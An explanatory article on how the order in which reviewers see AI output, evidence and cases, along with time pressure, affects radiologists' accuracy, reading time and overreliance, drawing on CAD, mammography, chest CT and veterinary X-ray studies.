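# How presentation order affects human review of AI outputs under time pressure

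## What presentation order means and how its effects are measured

Presentation order is the sequence in which a person checking an AI system's output sees the evidence, the AI's answer, the other cases waiting for review and the items on any list. Researchers vary this sequence to test whether it changes how long a check takes, how many errors the reviewer misses and how often the reviewer accepts wrong advice. Much of the work comes from radiology, where software that marks suspicious spots on scans has existed for decades.

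Suppose a radiologist starts a shift with a queue of sixty chest X-rays, each already scored by software from 0 to 100% for the chance that it shows a lung nodule. The system's setup determines whether she sees the score as soon as she opens the image or only after she has entered her own judgement, which sets the order of the AI's answer relative to hers. The queue also has an order, which may be by arrival, random, or highest score first. There can also be an order within a single case, such as a ranked list of six possible findings that she works through from top to bottom.

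A hospital can change any one of these orders without changing the others, and an experiment on one has to control for the others. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied when veterinary radiologists saw the AI's findings, and shuffled the images separately for each participant so that the order of cases would not favour one timing over another. Time pressure is a further variable, which can come from a deadline, a visible timer or a workload that leaves less time per case than the reviewer would choose. It can be present even in a study that did not vary it.

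### One-step and two-step workflows

In a one-step workflow, the reviewer can see the AI's output before recording any judgement. In a two-step workflow, she records a provisional judgement, then sees the AI's output and may revise. The terms come from Fogliato and colleagues. In their study, two-step participants finished their own findings, then had to click a button to reveal the AI's.

The one-step workflow gives the reviewer all the information from the start, so she only has to think the case through once. The two-step workflow protects her first judgement from the AI's mistakes, but she then has to reopen an analysis she has already completed. Fogliato and colleagues compare this to recovering from an interruption. They also cite older psychological research suggesting that people resist reversing a decision because they have put effort into it and look for evidence that confirms it.

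Radiologists use different terms for the same distinction. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes a concurrent reader as software whose results the radiologist can see while interpreting the images, and a second reader as software the radiologist turns on after reading the scan. These correspond to one-step and two-step workflows, respectively. Several studies cited in the statement found that concurrent reading was faster but that performance was slightly poorer.

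The phrase "AI first" can mean two things. It can mean that the human sees the AI's answer early but still reads the whole image. It can also mean that the AI acts as an independent first reader, providing the initial reading, and the radiologist only checks the results. Gleeson and colleagues wrote in early 2023 that AI was not licensed for clinical work as an independent first reader, and they worried that junior doctors on call might use it that way anyway. Evidence about early display does not apply to an independent first reader, because the human's task is different.

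### Sensitivity, specificity and the willingness to say "yes"

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases a reviewer calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases she calls negative. Both are needed to judge a reviewer, because she can reach 100% sensitivity by calling every case positive.

Suppose our radiologist reads 100 diseased and 100 healthy images and rates each from 1 (clearly healthy) to 4 (clearly diseased). She gives ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 10, 20, 30 and 40 of the diseased images, respectively, and to 40, 30, 20 and 10 of the healthy ones. She then has to choose the lowest rating that counts as a "yes". In the table, her ratings stay the same and only this cut-off changes.

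| She says "yes" to | Diseased cases called positive | Healthy cases called positive | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 4 only | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40% | 90% |
| Ratings 3 and 4 | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 70% | 70% |
| Ratings 2, 3 and 4 | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 90% | 40% |

In the lower rows of the table, she finds many more of the diseased cases but is no better at telling diseased from healthy. Psychologists call her cut-off for saying "yes" her criterion. If an early AI score merely made her more willing to say "yes", a study that reported only sensitivity would show a large improvement.

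The usual remedy is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the probability that the reader rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. A reader who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. For the radiologist above, the AUC is 0.75 in all three rows because it depends on her ratings, which are the same in each.

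The AUC has the opposite weakness. Patients are affected by the particular cut-off the reader uses, and the AUC does not show where that is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates programs that mark suspicious areas on medical images, and its guidance for their makers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), recommends a summary of the whole curve for the primary analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside. The FDA also wants those two figures to come from an explicit decision by the reader, such as whether to call a patient back, and not from ratings that a statistician converts afterwards.

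### Time per case, overreliance and underreliance

Average time per case can be misleading. Gleeson and colleagues cite mammography data in which AI shortened the reading of normal cases and slightly lengthened the reading of abnormal ones, so the average saving depends on how many abnormal cases the researchers include. In a two-step workflow, the measured time must also include both the provisional judgement and the revision, because timing the revision alone would make the workflow look faster than it is.

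Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that agreement with the AI alone does not measure either. For example, two reviewers might each check the same 100 yes-or-no cases, of which the AI gets 20 wrong. The first follows the AI on 12 of the 20 cases it gets wrong and 72 of the 80 it gets right. The second follows it on 4 of the 20 and all of the 80. Both agree with the AI 84 times, but the first has an overreliance rate of 60%, an underreliance rate of 10% and 80 correct answers, while the second has rates of 20% and 0% and 96 correct answers.

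Even the overreliance rate doesn't show how many of those 12 errors the AI caused. The reviewer might have made some of them unaided, on images that are hard for everybody. To tell which, a researcher needs to know the reviewer's judgment before she saw the AI's answer, or how similar reviewers do without it.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists have a standard way to get at that earlier thought, the judge-advisor system. A person makes an initial judgement, receives advice and then gives a final judgement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once, follows this pattern and derives its measures of reliance by comparing the initial judgement with the final one. When the judgements are numbers, the comparison takes a simple form:

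weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If our radiologist first puts the chance of a nodule at 40%, sees that the AI puts it at 60% and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the AI's figure. The weight is 0 if she keeps her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the AI's. It is undefined when the two estimates are equal, because the denominator is zero, and erratic when they are close. For yes-or-no answers, which the formula does not suit, researchers can count how often people switch to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it.

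Nobody can compute the weight in a one-step workflow, because the workflow doesn't record what the person would have answered without the AI. Suppose the radiologist sees the AI's 60% together with the image and answers 50%. If she would have said 40% on her own, the weight is 0.5. If she would have said 20%, it is 30/40, or 0.75, and if she would have said 50% anyway, she ignored the AI and the weight is zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which sets out a formal definition of reliance, assumes access to the person's own prediction from before the AI's recommendation. Asking for that prediction, however, would turn the one-step workflow under study into a two-step one.

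This helps explain why experiments use sequential protocols more often than concurrent ones. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis analysed, 20 used a sequential protocol and only 4 a concurrent one (some used both). Most of the findings about reliance therefore concern people who had already committed to an answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments also tested novices.

A study of order has to compare groups of people or separate sessions, using outcomes that exist in both workflows, such as accuracy, time and overreliance. Fogliato and colleagues assigned each radiologist to only one workflow. This rules out carry-over, but in a small study, differences in skill between the groups can distort the results. Alternatively, the same people can read the same cases twice. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between these sessions so that readers don't remember the images. When the software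 serves as a second reader, the FDA also accepts a single session in which the radiologist reads the scan alone and then immediately sees the software's marks. This design measures what the marks add to a finished reading, but not what would have happened if they had been there from the start, because every reader starts unaided.

### Anchoring, and why a deadline might matter

Anchoring is the influence of an early piece of information on a later judgement. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) summarise an account from earlier psychology in which people start from the anchor and use mental effort to adjust away from it, and may stop adjusting sooner under time pressure. They regard an AI recommendation as such an anchor.

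In a hypothetical case, the AI gives an image a score of 80%, and a thorough reading would lower the radiologist's estimate to 30%. She calls anything above 50% positive. She starts at 80% and lowers her estimate by ten points for each feature she examines. After five features she reaches 30% and rejects the AI's answer. If a deadline stops her after two, she is still at 60% and accepts the AI's mistake.

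In a two-step workflow, the reviewer's anchor is more likely to be her own provisional answer. Suppose her answer is 30% and the AI's is 80%, and the AI is correct this time. If she moves 10 points toward the AI's answer for each feature she re-examines, the third feature takes her past 50% and she says "yes". A deadline after two features leaves her at 50%, which is not quite enough. The mechanism that produced overreliance in the one-step case produces underreliance here.

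So the hypothesis to test against the later evidence is that a deadline raises overreliance when the AI's answer comes first, and raises it less, or not at all, when the reviewer commits to a judgement first. Swaroop and colleagues expected roughly this before their first experiment. It may be wrong, because a provisional judgement made in a hurry is likely to be poor, and a reviewer who knows this may give it up easily. She may also be too rushed to look at the advice.

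Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. It differs from anchoring, in which the reviewer does examine the image but stops too early. Both can lead to the same wrong answer, and an overreliance rate does not distinguish between them. A rise in overreliance under a deadline would therefore fit the anchoring hypothesis without proving it.

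### Rare targets

The order of cases raises a different problem, the low-prevalence effect: people tend to miss targets that seldom appear. In a screening queue, almost every image is healthy. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) brought the effect to wide attention in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms as examples. Prevalence, the share of cases that contain the target, is 50% in a typical laboratory search, whereas *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer in North American screening at three or four cases per 1,000 women.

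In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect of prevalence in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary screening workload, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six radiologists from the same practice read all 100 cases in a single sitting of about three hours, with cancer in half of them, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant. Prevalence was not the only difference between the settings, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should,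 if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

Most of the effect seems to be a shift in the cut-off, up the table of ratings above. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say "yes", by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not change reliably. The true average may be smaller, because the shifts were larger in the less precise studies. The shift was also larger in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which seldom happens in a clinic.

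Some studies don't find the effect or explain it differently. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

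The effect of prevalence matters for people reviewing AI output because sorting a queue by AI score puts the likely positives first. Reviewers then see a high prevalence early and a very low one later. The effect also limits what reader studies can show. The FDA warns that adding diseased cases to a test set will probably change how readers perform.

It is unclear whether a deadline makes rare targets even harder to find. Caruso and colleagues describe one model with two thresholds, one for saying "yes" and one for how long a person searches before giving up. A time limit should directly affect the second. They expected short limits to make people more reluctant to say "yes", but found no significant difference between searches with no limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds, and limits under 6 seconds. They suspect that the experiments with strict deadlines also used simpler displays, which could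 have hidden an effect.

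## Computer marks on CT scans and mammograms, shown during or after the first reading

Detection software puts a circle or box on each spot in a scan that might be abnormal, and the radiologist decides what it is. The marks can appear before she starts searching or after she has finished, so researchers can use the same software to compare a one-step workflow with a two-step one. They have usually measured reading time without limiting it, so these studies vary presentation order but not time pressure.

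### The steps in each mode

Suppose our radiologist is looking for lung nodules, small round spots that can be an early sign of cancer, on a CT scan of the chest. In second-reader mode, she scrolls through the whole scan unaided and records every nodule she finds. Then she turns on the computer's marks. She checks each mark that doesn't fall on a nodule she has already recorded, and decides whether it is a nodule she missed or a false alarm, such as a place where two blood vessels cross. She finalises her list only after checking these marks.

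In concurrent mode, the marks are visible when the reader opens the scan. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the reader first accepts or rejects each mark and then searches for anything the software missed. This takes one round of reading instead of two. However, the reader starts searching only after seeing the software's list, and has to search carefully even if the list looks complete.

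The FDA's second-reader mode follows the steps above. In its concurrent mode, the software's output is available at any time during the reading, so the radiologist could go straight to the marks or scroll through the images as usual and judge each mark when she reaches it. Two radiologists using the same concurrent software might therefore see the evidence in different orders.

### Reading time

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies in which the same radiologists read the same chest CT scans with and without computer marks. The studies were published between 2010 and 2022 and covered 805 patients. Only a few could be included in the averages for reading time.

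| Mode | Studies pooled | Average change per scan, compared with unaided reading | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | 3 | 77.54 seconds longer | 57.5 seconds shorter to 212.6 longer | 0.132 |
| Concurrent reader | 2 | 11.39 seconds shorter | 498.7 seconds shorter to 476.0 longer | 0.816 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the marks had no effect on average reading time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Neither result meets that threshold, but this doesn't show that the marks make no difference. The interval for concurrent reading runs from more than eight minutes faster to almost eight minutes slower. It is this wide because it is based on only two studies. Unaided readings in most of the studies took only two to four minutes, so the marks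 could not have shortened those readings by eight minutes.

Calculated from the intervals, the standard error of the average is fairly similar for the two modes, at about 31 seconds for second-reader mode and 38 seconds for concurrent mode. The method Singh and colleagues used multiplies the standard error by 4.3 to get a 95% interval when there are three studies, and by 12.7 when there are two. With many studies, the multiplier would be 1.96. If the second-reader average had the same standard error but came from many studies, its interval would run from about 16 to 139 seconds and exclude zero.

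Second-reader mode is also likely to take longer because it adds work to a full unaided reading. It can be faster only if radiologists rush the first part because they know help is coming. How much time it adds is still uncertain. The average increase of 77.54 seconds would be between a third and just over half of a typical unaided reading in these studies, but it rises to 96 seconds without one study and falls to 62 without another. Singh and colleagues also left out a study whose scans contained 9.5 nodules on average and took almost ten minutes each to read unaided, so the average applies to scans with fewer nodules.

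Concurrent reading could still plausibly save time, add time or make no difference. Singh and colleagues couldn't compare it directly with second reading, and the averages for the two modes come from partly different studies, so the 89-second difference between those averages doesn't show that concurrent reading is faster by that amount.

### Nodules found and false alarms

A scan can contain several nodules, so sensitivity in these studies means the share of nodules found, not the share of diseased patients. The seven studies, by lead author, are those of Bogoni, Foti, Hsu, Kozuka, Murchison, Roos and Takaishi. Singh and colleagues give these results:

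| Study | Mode | Sensitivity, unaided | Sensitivity, with marks | False positives per scan, unaided | False positives per scan, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foti (2010) | Second | 73.6% | 85.7% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Roos (2010) | Second | 53% | 69% | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Bogoni (2012) | Second | 44% | 57% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Kozuka (2020) | Second | 20.9% | 38% | 1.11 | 2.97 |
| Hsu (2021) | Second | 64% | 82% | not given | not given |
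| Hsu (2021) | Concurrent | 64% | 80% | not given | not given |
| Takaishi (2020) | Concurrent | 72% | 84% | not given | not given |
| Murchison (2022) | Concurrent | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Sensitivity rose in every study. Three of them (Bogoni, Foti and Kozuka) reported enough detail for pooling. In those, radiologists found 1.39 times as many nodules with marks as without (95% interval 1.08 to 1.79), and their sensitivity rose by 14 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 18). The gain in percentage points varied less between studies than the ratio did. Kozuka's readers nearly doubled their sensitivity and Foti's raised theirs by only a sixth, but the gains were 17 and 12 points. Both pooled intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats readings by the same person, or of the same scan, as independent.

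False positives rose in four of the five studies that counted them. Readers may therefore have found some of the extra nodules because they were more willing to say "yes", not because they were better at distinguishing nodules. The studies counted false positives differently, so figures in the columns are comparable only within each study. Singh and colleagues couldn't determine whether early marks produce more false positives than late ones.

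Aided sensitivities in the table range from 80% to 84% for concurrent reading and from 38% to 86% for second-reader mode. The narrower range doesn't necessarily show that concurrent reading is more dependable, because the concurrent studies are all recent and used newer software. The labels are also uncertain. Singh and colleagues describe Murchison's software as a second reader in their list of systems and as a concurrent reader in their list of results.

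### Trials that compared the two modes directly

A better comparison has the same people read the same scans in both modes. Hsu's team had three residents and three senior radiologists read scans from 150 patients this way. The readers found 64% of the nodules unaided, 82% when the marks appeared after the first reading and 80% when they appeared during it, so they got almost all of the benefit in either order.

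Earlier trials had conflicting results. Nair and colleagues describe a 2007 trial by Beyer's team in which concurrent reading was faster, but radiologists found only as many nodules as they did unaided, or fewer. They suggest that the radiologists found some nodules because of the marks but missed others because they spent less time searching. Nair and colleagues also describe a 2013 trial by Matsumoto, Ohno and Aoki in which concurrent reading was faster and improved sensitivity.

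*The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2021), a review of 38 studies of chest imaging, includes Beyer's figures. In one mode, sensitivity fell from 56.5% to 52.9% and reading time fell from 294 to 274 seconds. In the other, sensitivity rose from 56.6% to 61.6% and reading took 43 seconds longer. Li and colleagues call the faster mode the second-reader mode, but Nair and colleagues report the reverse. Nair's version is more plausible, because adding a stage to a finished reading shouldn't shorten it.

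The mix-up may have come from how Li and colleagues sort studies. They count a study as concurrent if the radiologists couldn't see their earlier unaided answers when they read with the software. That rule depends on how researchers arranged the sessions, so a study could count as concurrent even if radiologists received the marks late in a separate session.

### The extra look in a sequential study

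Twenty of the 38 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed were sequential, with the unaided reading followed by the aided one in the same sitting. This design is quick and compares two judgements made minutes apart by the same person, but the second judgement also benefits from the extra time spent looking at the scan.

Suppose our radiologist finds 64 of 100 nodules unaided and 82 after checking the marks. If she had spent the same extra time looking without marks, she might have found 70. In that case, the marks added only 12 of the 18 extra nodules. A study that records only the 64 and the 82 can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the extra time.

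The FDA raises this concern for devices whose instructions describe different reading conditions from those in the study. A hospital can reasonably expect a gain of about 18 if it uses the software exactly as the study did, with the same extra time, but not if its workload leaves no time for a second look.

The FDA also warns that a reader may "undercall" the unaided reading. Our radiologist knows she will get another chance, so she might leave out four doubtful nodules at first and record 60. The apparent benefit then grows from 18 to 22. The FDA suggests ending some randomly chosen cases after the unaided reading, and telling the reader only when she has finished it, so that she has a reason to treat every first reading as final.

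This remedy addresses undercalling but not the extra time, because readers still spend longer on the cases that continue. To isolate the effect of the marks, researchers would need a control group that takes a second unaided look of the same length. The FDA accepts double reading by two clinicians as a control for second-reader software, but the second clinician may notice different things from the first.

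The main alternative to the sequential design is a cross-over study. A reader first reads half of the cases unaided and the other half with marks, then after a break reads each half the other way. If practice improves her readings in the second session, it improves half of the unaided readings and half of the aided ones, so the effect cancels out. Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010), in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, describe the cross-over design as the one researchers consider most valid, and the sequential design as faster and cheaper but possibly biased. However, the cross-over design adds noise because the same person reads somewhat differently from one day to the next.

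Even a cross-over study doesn't equalise looking time if the software is used as a second reader, because people in the aided session still read the images twice. The two-point advantage Hsu found for showing marks after the first reading could therefore come from the extra look, and it is small enough to be due to chance.

### Early marks from radiographers

Early marks can also come from people. In the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial, Nair and colleagues tested marks made by four radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners. Before taking part, the radiographers completed training that ended with a test in which they had to find at least 80% of the nodules on 25 scans.

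A radiographer read each scan first and saved a record of each nodule they found. The radiologist then opened the scan without the radiographer present, accepted, rejected or amended each record, and searched for nodules the radiographer had missed. Four experienced radiologists each spent two months reading this way and two months reading alone, and two started with each method. They read the scans of 369 people during the trial's normal work in 2012.

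| Radiologist | Sensitivity, alone | Sensitivity, with marks | False positives per scan, alone | False positives per scan, with marks | Minutes per scan, alone | Minutes per scan, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.9% | 90.4% | 0.31 | 0.37 | 12.4 | 8.6 |
| B | 79.8% | 98.2% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| C | 62.2% | 84.5% | 0.06 | 0.21 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| D | 89.2% | 90.1% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
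| Average | 77.5% | 90.8% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 9.1 | 7.2 |

Sensitivity rose statistically significantly for A, B and C, false positives rose significantly for B and C, and reading time fell significantly for A, B and D. Radiologist D, who was already finding the most nodules, saved time but gained almost no sensitivity. The readers with the largest gains in sensitivity also had the largest increases in false positives, which suggests that the marks lowered their threshold for calling a spot a nodule. Nair and colleagues suspect that radiologists hesitate to reject a small spot that has already been marked, but their design can't show whether a radiologist would have made the same false positives without the marks.

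The reported times cover only the radiologist's work and exclude the radiographer's reading. They also include entering results in a database. A radiologist who accepted a record didn't have to write a new one, so part of the saving may come from less paperwork rather than less searching. The radiologists timed themselves to the nearest minute and left out between 0% and 29% of their cases, depending on the reader and condition. Nair and colleagues estimate that a national screening programme would need about 187,500 readings a year. At the average saving of 1.9 minutes per reading, that would free almost 6,000 hours of radiologists' time a year.

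Because this was real screening, each radiologist read different patients in the two conditions, although the number of nodules per scan was similar. The study also had no second-reader condition, so it shows how early marks compare with no marks, but not whether late marks would have done as well.

### Where readers look

Eye tracking can show how early marks change the search. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested 47 people who weren't radiologists. They had to find the letter T in images that also contained several Ls (Diagnostic Imaging, *CAD May Result in Incomplete Image Observation*, 2012). In the first experiment, people found 81% of the targets when no marks were shown; when the software's marks were shown, they found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones (Health Imaging, *Missing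 the mark*).

These figures allow a rough calculation of how good the software has to be. If it marks a share m of the targets, people with marks find 97m + 56(1 − m) per cent of them, which exceeds 81% only when m is above 0.61. Software that marks fewer than about six in ten targets would make these searchers find fewer targets overall, assuming the 97% and 56% stay the same. Those rates might change, since people may search harder when they know the software is poor.

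Drew and colleagues concluded that marks can create a sense of certainty that leads to an incomplete search. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* reports that participants in their study paid more attention to the marked areas and spent less time searching elsewhere. In a second experiment, Drew and colleagues made the targets and the other letters look more alike, so that the marks helped mainly with telling them apart. The overall benefit of the marks was only marginally significant in that experiment.

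In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The software gave suspicious regions a score from 1 to 100. With AI, the radiologists looked at the lesion region for 5.4 seconds, up from 4.4 without it, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area, down from 11.1%. Total reading time barely changed (29.4 seconds unaided and 30.8 with AI), so they seem to have shifted attention from the rest of the breast to the suspicious regions. Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, but the changes in sensitivity and specificity were not statistically significant.

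The narrower search did no harm on average in this study. Even unaided, the radiologists looked directly at only a ninth of the breast and still performed very well, so they did not necessarily ignore the areas they didn't look at directly. But an average over all the mammograms could hide worse performance on the few cancers that the software failed to mark.

In a smaller study, radiologists searched more of the lungs when marks were shown. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible nodules. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also took 4.9 seconds longer over the whole image, and their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Practice may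 explain some of this, because everyone read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. But AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a similar result for CT scans of the colon, where radiologists looked at polyps sooner and took longer to read the scans when marks were shown.

The radiologists in both the mammogram and the chest X-ray studies spent longer on the lesions when they had help. Whether they then search more or less of the rest of the image seems to depend on the task and perhaps on the reader.

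Another option is to show the software's findings only where the radiologist asks for them. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation that lets radiologists probe a spot in the mammogram to see whether the software found anything there. This keeps the marks from distracting radiologists during their own search, but the software can't alert them to a lesion they don't think to probe. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers said the team is now comparing AI information shown as soon as a case opens with information shown on request.

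### Subsequent search misses

People who find one target in an image are more likely to miss a second one. Psychologists call these errors subsequent search misses. An older name, "satisfaction of search", reflects the idea that people are satisfied with the first find and stop too early. Another explanation is that they keep looking for more of the same kind of target and overlook a different kind.

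Marks could plausibly cause such misses. If a scan contains two nodules and the software marks one, our radiologist finds the first within seconds and may search the rest of the scan less carefully. But she could also miss the unmarked nodule because she takes the absence of a mark to mean that nothing is there, which could happen even if it were the only nodule on the scan.

To tell these apart, researchers would need some scans with one unmarked nodule and others with both an unmarked nodule and a marked one. They would then compare readings of each kind with readings of the same scans without any marks. If marks cause subsequent search misses, they should reduce detection of the unmarked nodule more when a marked one is also present.

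Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues provide part of this comparison with twelve X-rays that each had a single nodule and no box, even in the session with boxes. One radiologist found 8 of the 12 nodules in the session without boxes but only 2 in the session with them, despite knowing that the software would miss one nodule in five. The other two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes. Since there was no first target to find, the six extra misses can't be subsequent search misses. It seems more likely that the radiologist took the absence of a box to mean there was no nodule, although twelve images and one reader are weak evidence.

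No study has yet shown directly that computer marks cause subsequent search misses, including the studies with several nodules per scan. In Beyer's trial, sensitivity fell when marks were shown early, but this could be due to such misses or to the shorter reading time. In the UK screening study, sensitivity rose overall, so any such misses were fewer than the extra nodules found.

*Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reviews evidence that people have a poor memory for where they have already searched, and often look at the same items repeatedly before finding a simple target. A radiologist who goes to the marks first and then searches the rest of the image may therefore not know which areas she has yet to check. In second-reader mode, the marks appear after her first search, so they can't interrupt it, though she may search less carefully if she is counting on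 them.

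## Veterinary radiologists who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's

Some AI systems mark where a radiologist should look. Others give a diagnosis, so a radiologist who reads the images first must then decide whether to keep their own diagnosis when they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues studied this situation with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Earlier studies comparing this workflow with showing the AI's answer from the start had mixed results and mostly used lay participants.

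Eleven of the radiologists used the one-step workflow and eight used the two-step workflow. They all read the same 40 X-rays of dogs. They had no deadline, so the experiment varied presentation order but not time pressure.

### The task and the answer key

For each X-ray, the radiologists went through a list of 33 possible findings. They moved a slider to show how likely each one was, answered yes or no, and could say they would want a colleague's second opinion. The sliders started at 0% and the answers at "no". The AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more with a red triangle.

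The X-rays came from a collection that 10 to 13 other radiologists had already read independently. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of those radiologists had reported it. They chose more of the images that had caused the most disagreement, because the AI can influence people more on hard images. This makes an effect of order easier to detect, but the effect may be smaller on ordinary X-rays. It also makes the answer key less reliable. A finding reported by 6 of 11 radiologists counts as present, but a participant who marks it absent could well be right.

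Each radiologist gave 1,320 yes-or-no answers (40 images times 33 findings), but only 91 of the findings (7%) were present according to the answer key. A radiologist who left every answer at "no" would have been 93% accurate, which is better than either group, and would have agreed with the AI 89% of the time, because it flagged only 11% of the findings. Overall accuracy and agreement are therefore poor measures of how the radiologists used the AI, and the flagged findings are more informative.

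### Agreement with the AI

| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings called present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings called present | 7% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 83% |
| Specificity | 92% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |

The difference in overall agreement had a p-value of 0.04, and the difference for flagged findings had a p-value of 0.07. Fogliato and colleagues had chosen a significance threshold of 0.1, which is looser than the usual 0.05.

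They also compared findings just below and just above the 60% threshold. The AI's confidence is almost the same for these findings, but only those above the threshold have a red triangle. The one-step group called 20% of findings present when the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% when it was between 60% and 65%, an increase of 28 points. The two-step group went from 25% to 40%, an increase of 15 points. The two-step group made nearly all of its decisions before seeing any triangles, so most of its increase probably reflects differences between the findings themselves. The 13-point gap between the two increases is a rough estimate of how much an early triangle adds.

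Seeing the AI's flags early made little difference for findings that need immediate medical care. When the AI flagged one of these, the one-step group called it present 67% of the time and the two-step group 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Early flags also made more difference for findings that radiologists often disagree about (73% and 64%), and almost none for the rest. The answer key is least reliable for the disputed findings, so it is hard to tell whether the early flags made those calls better or worse. These breakdowns are weaker evidence than the main comparison because Fogliato and colleagues chose them after seeing their main results.

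The radiologists in the two-step group revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI. In 47 of these revisions they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one that it had not flagged. Together, the revisions raised their agreement with the AI by only about 0.6 percentage points, so their final answers were close to those they would have given without it.

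### Less overreliance and less use of good advice

Fogliato and colleagues separated correct from incorrect AI output only for the findings that radiologists usually agree about, where the answer key is most reliable. When the AI was right, the one-step group was 96% accurate and the two-step group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the groups were 62% and 66% accurate, respectively. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had given the same answer as the AI. Overreliance was therefore 38% in the one-step group and 34% in the two-step group, while underreliance was 4% and 6%.

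The two-step group agreed less with the AI than the one-step group did, whether the AI was right or wrong, except when it correctly flagged a finding. In those cases, the two-step group missed the finding 8% of the time and the one-step group 11%. The one-step group's gain from correct advice was fewer false positives.

A reluctance to revise can explain both the lower overreliance and the higher underreliance. If the radiologist keeps her first answer whatever the AI's answer is, she won't adopt the AI's mistakes, but she also won't correct her own when the AI is right. To avoid both problems, she would need to tell good advice from bad, and committing first gives her no new information about that.

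Which workflow is more accurate then depends on how often the AI is right. The one-step group was 2 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share r of the findings, the one-step workflow's advantage in percentage points is

2r − 4(1 − r)

The one-step workflow does better when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Across all 33 findings, the AI was right 94% of the time, which would put the one-step workflow ahead by about 1.6 points. If the AI were right only half the time, the two-step workflow would be ahead by one point.

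These figures illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it precisely. The 4-point difference when the AI was wrong is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points. Radiologists would also probably trust an AI less if they noticed it was wrong half the time.

### Time, second opinions and usefulness

Fogliato and colleagues expected the two-step workflow to be slower, but the two groups' average times were almost identical, at 189 and 191 seconds per image. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over a minute per image to more than six. The difference between the groups has a standard error of about 42 seconds, so either workflow could still be more than a minute slower per image.

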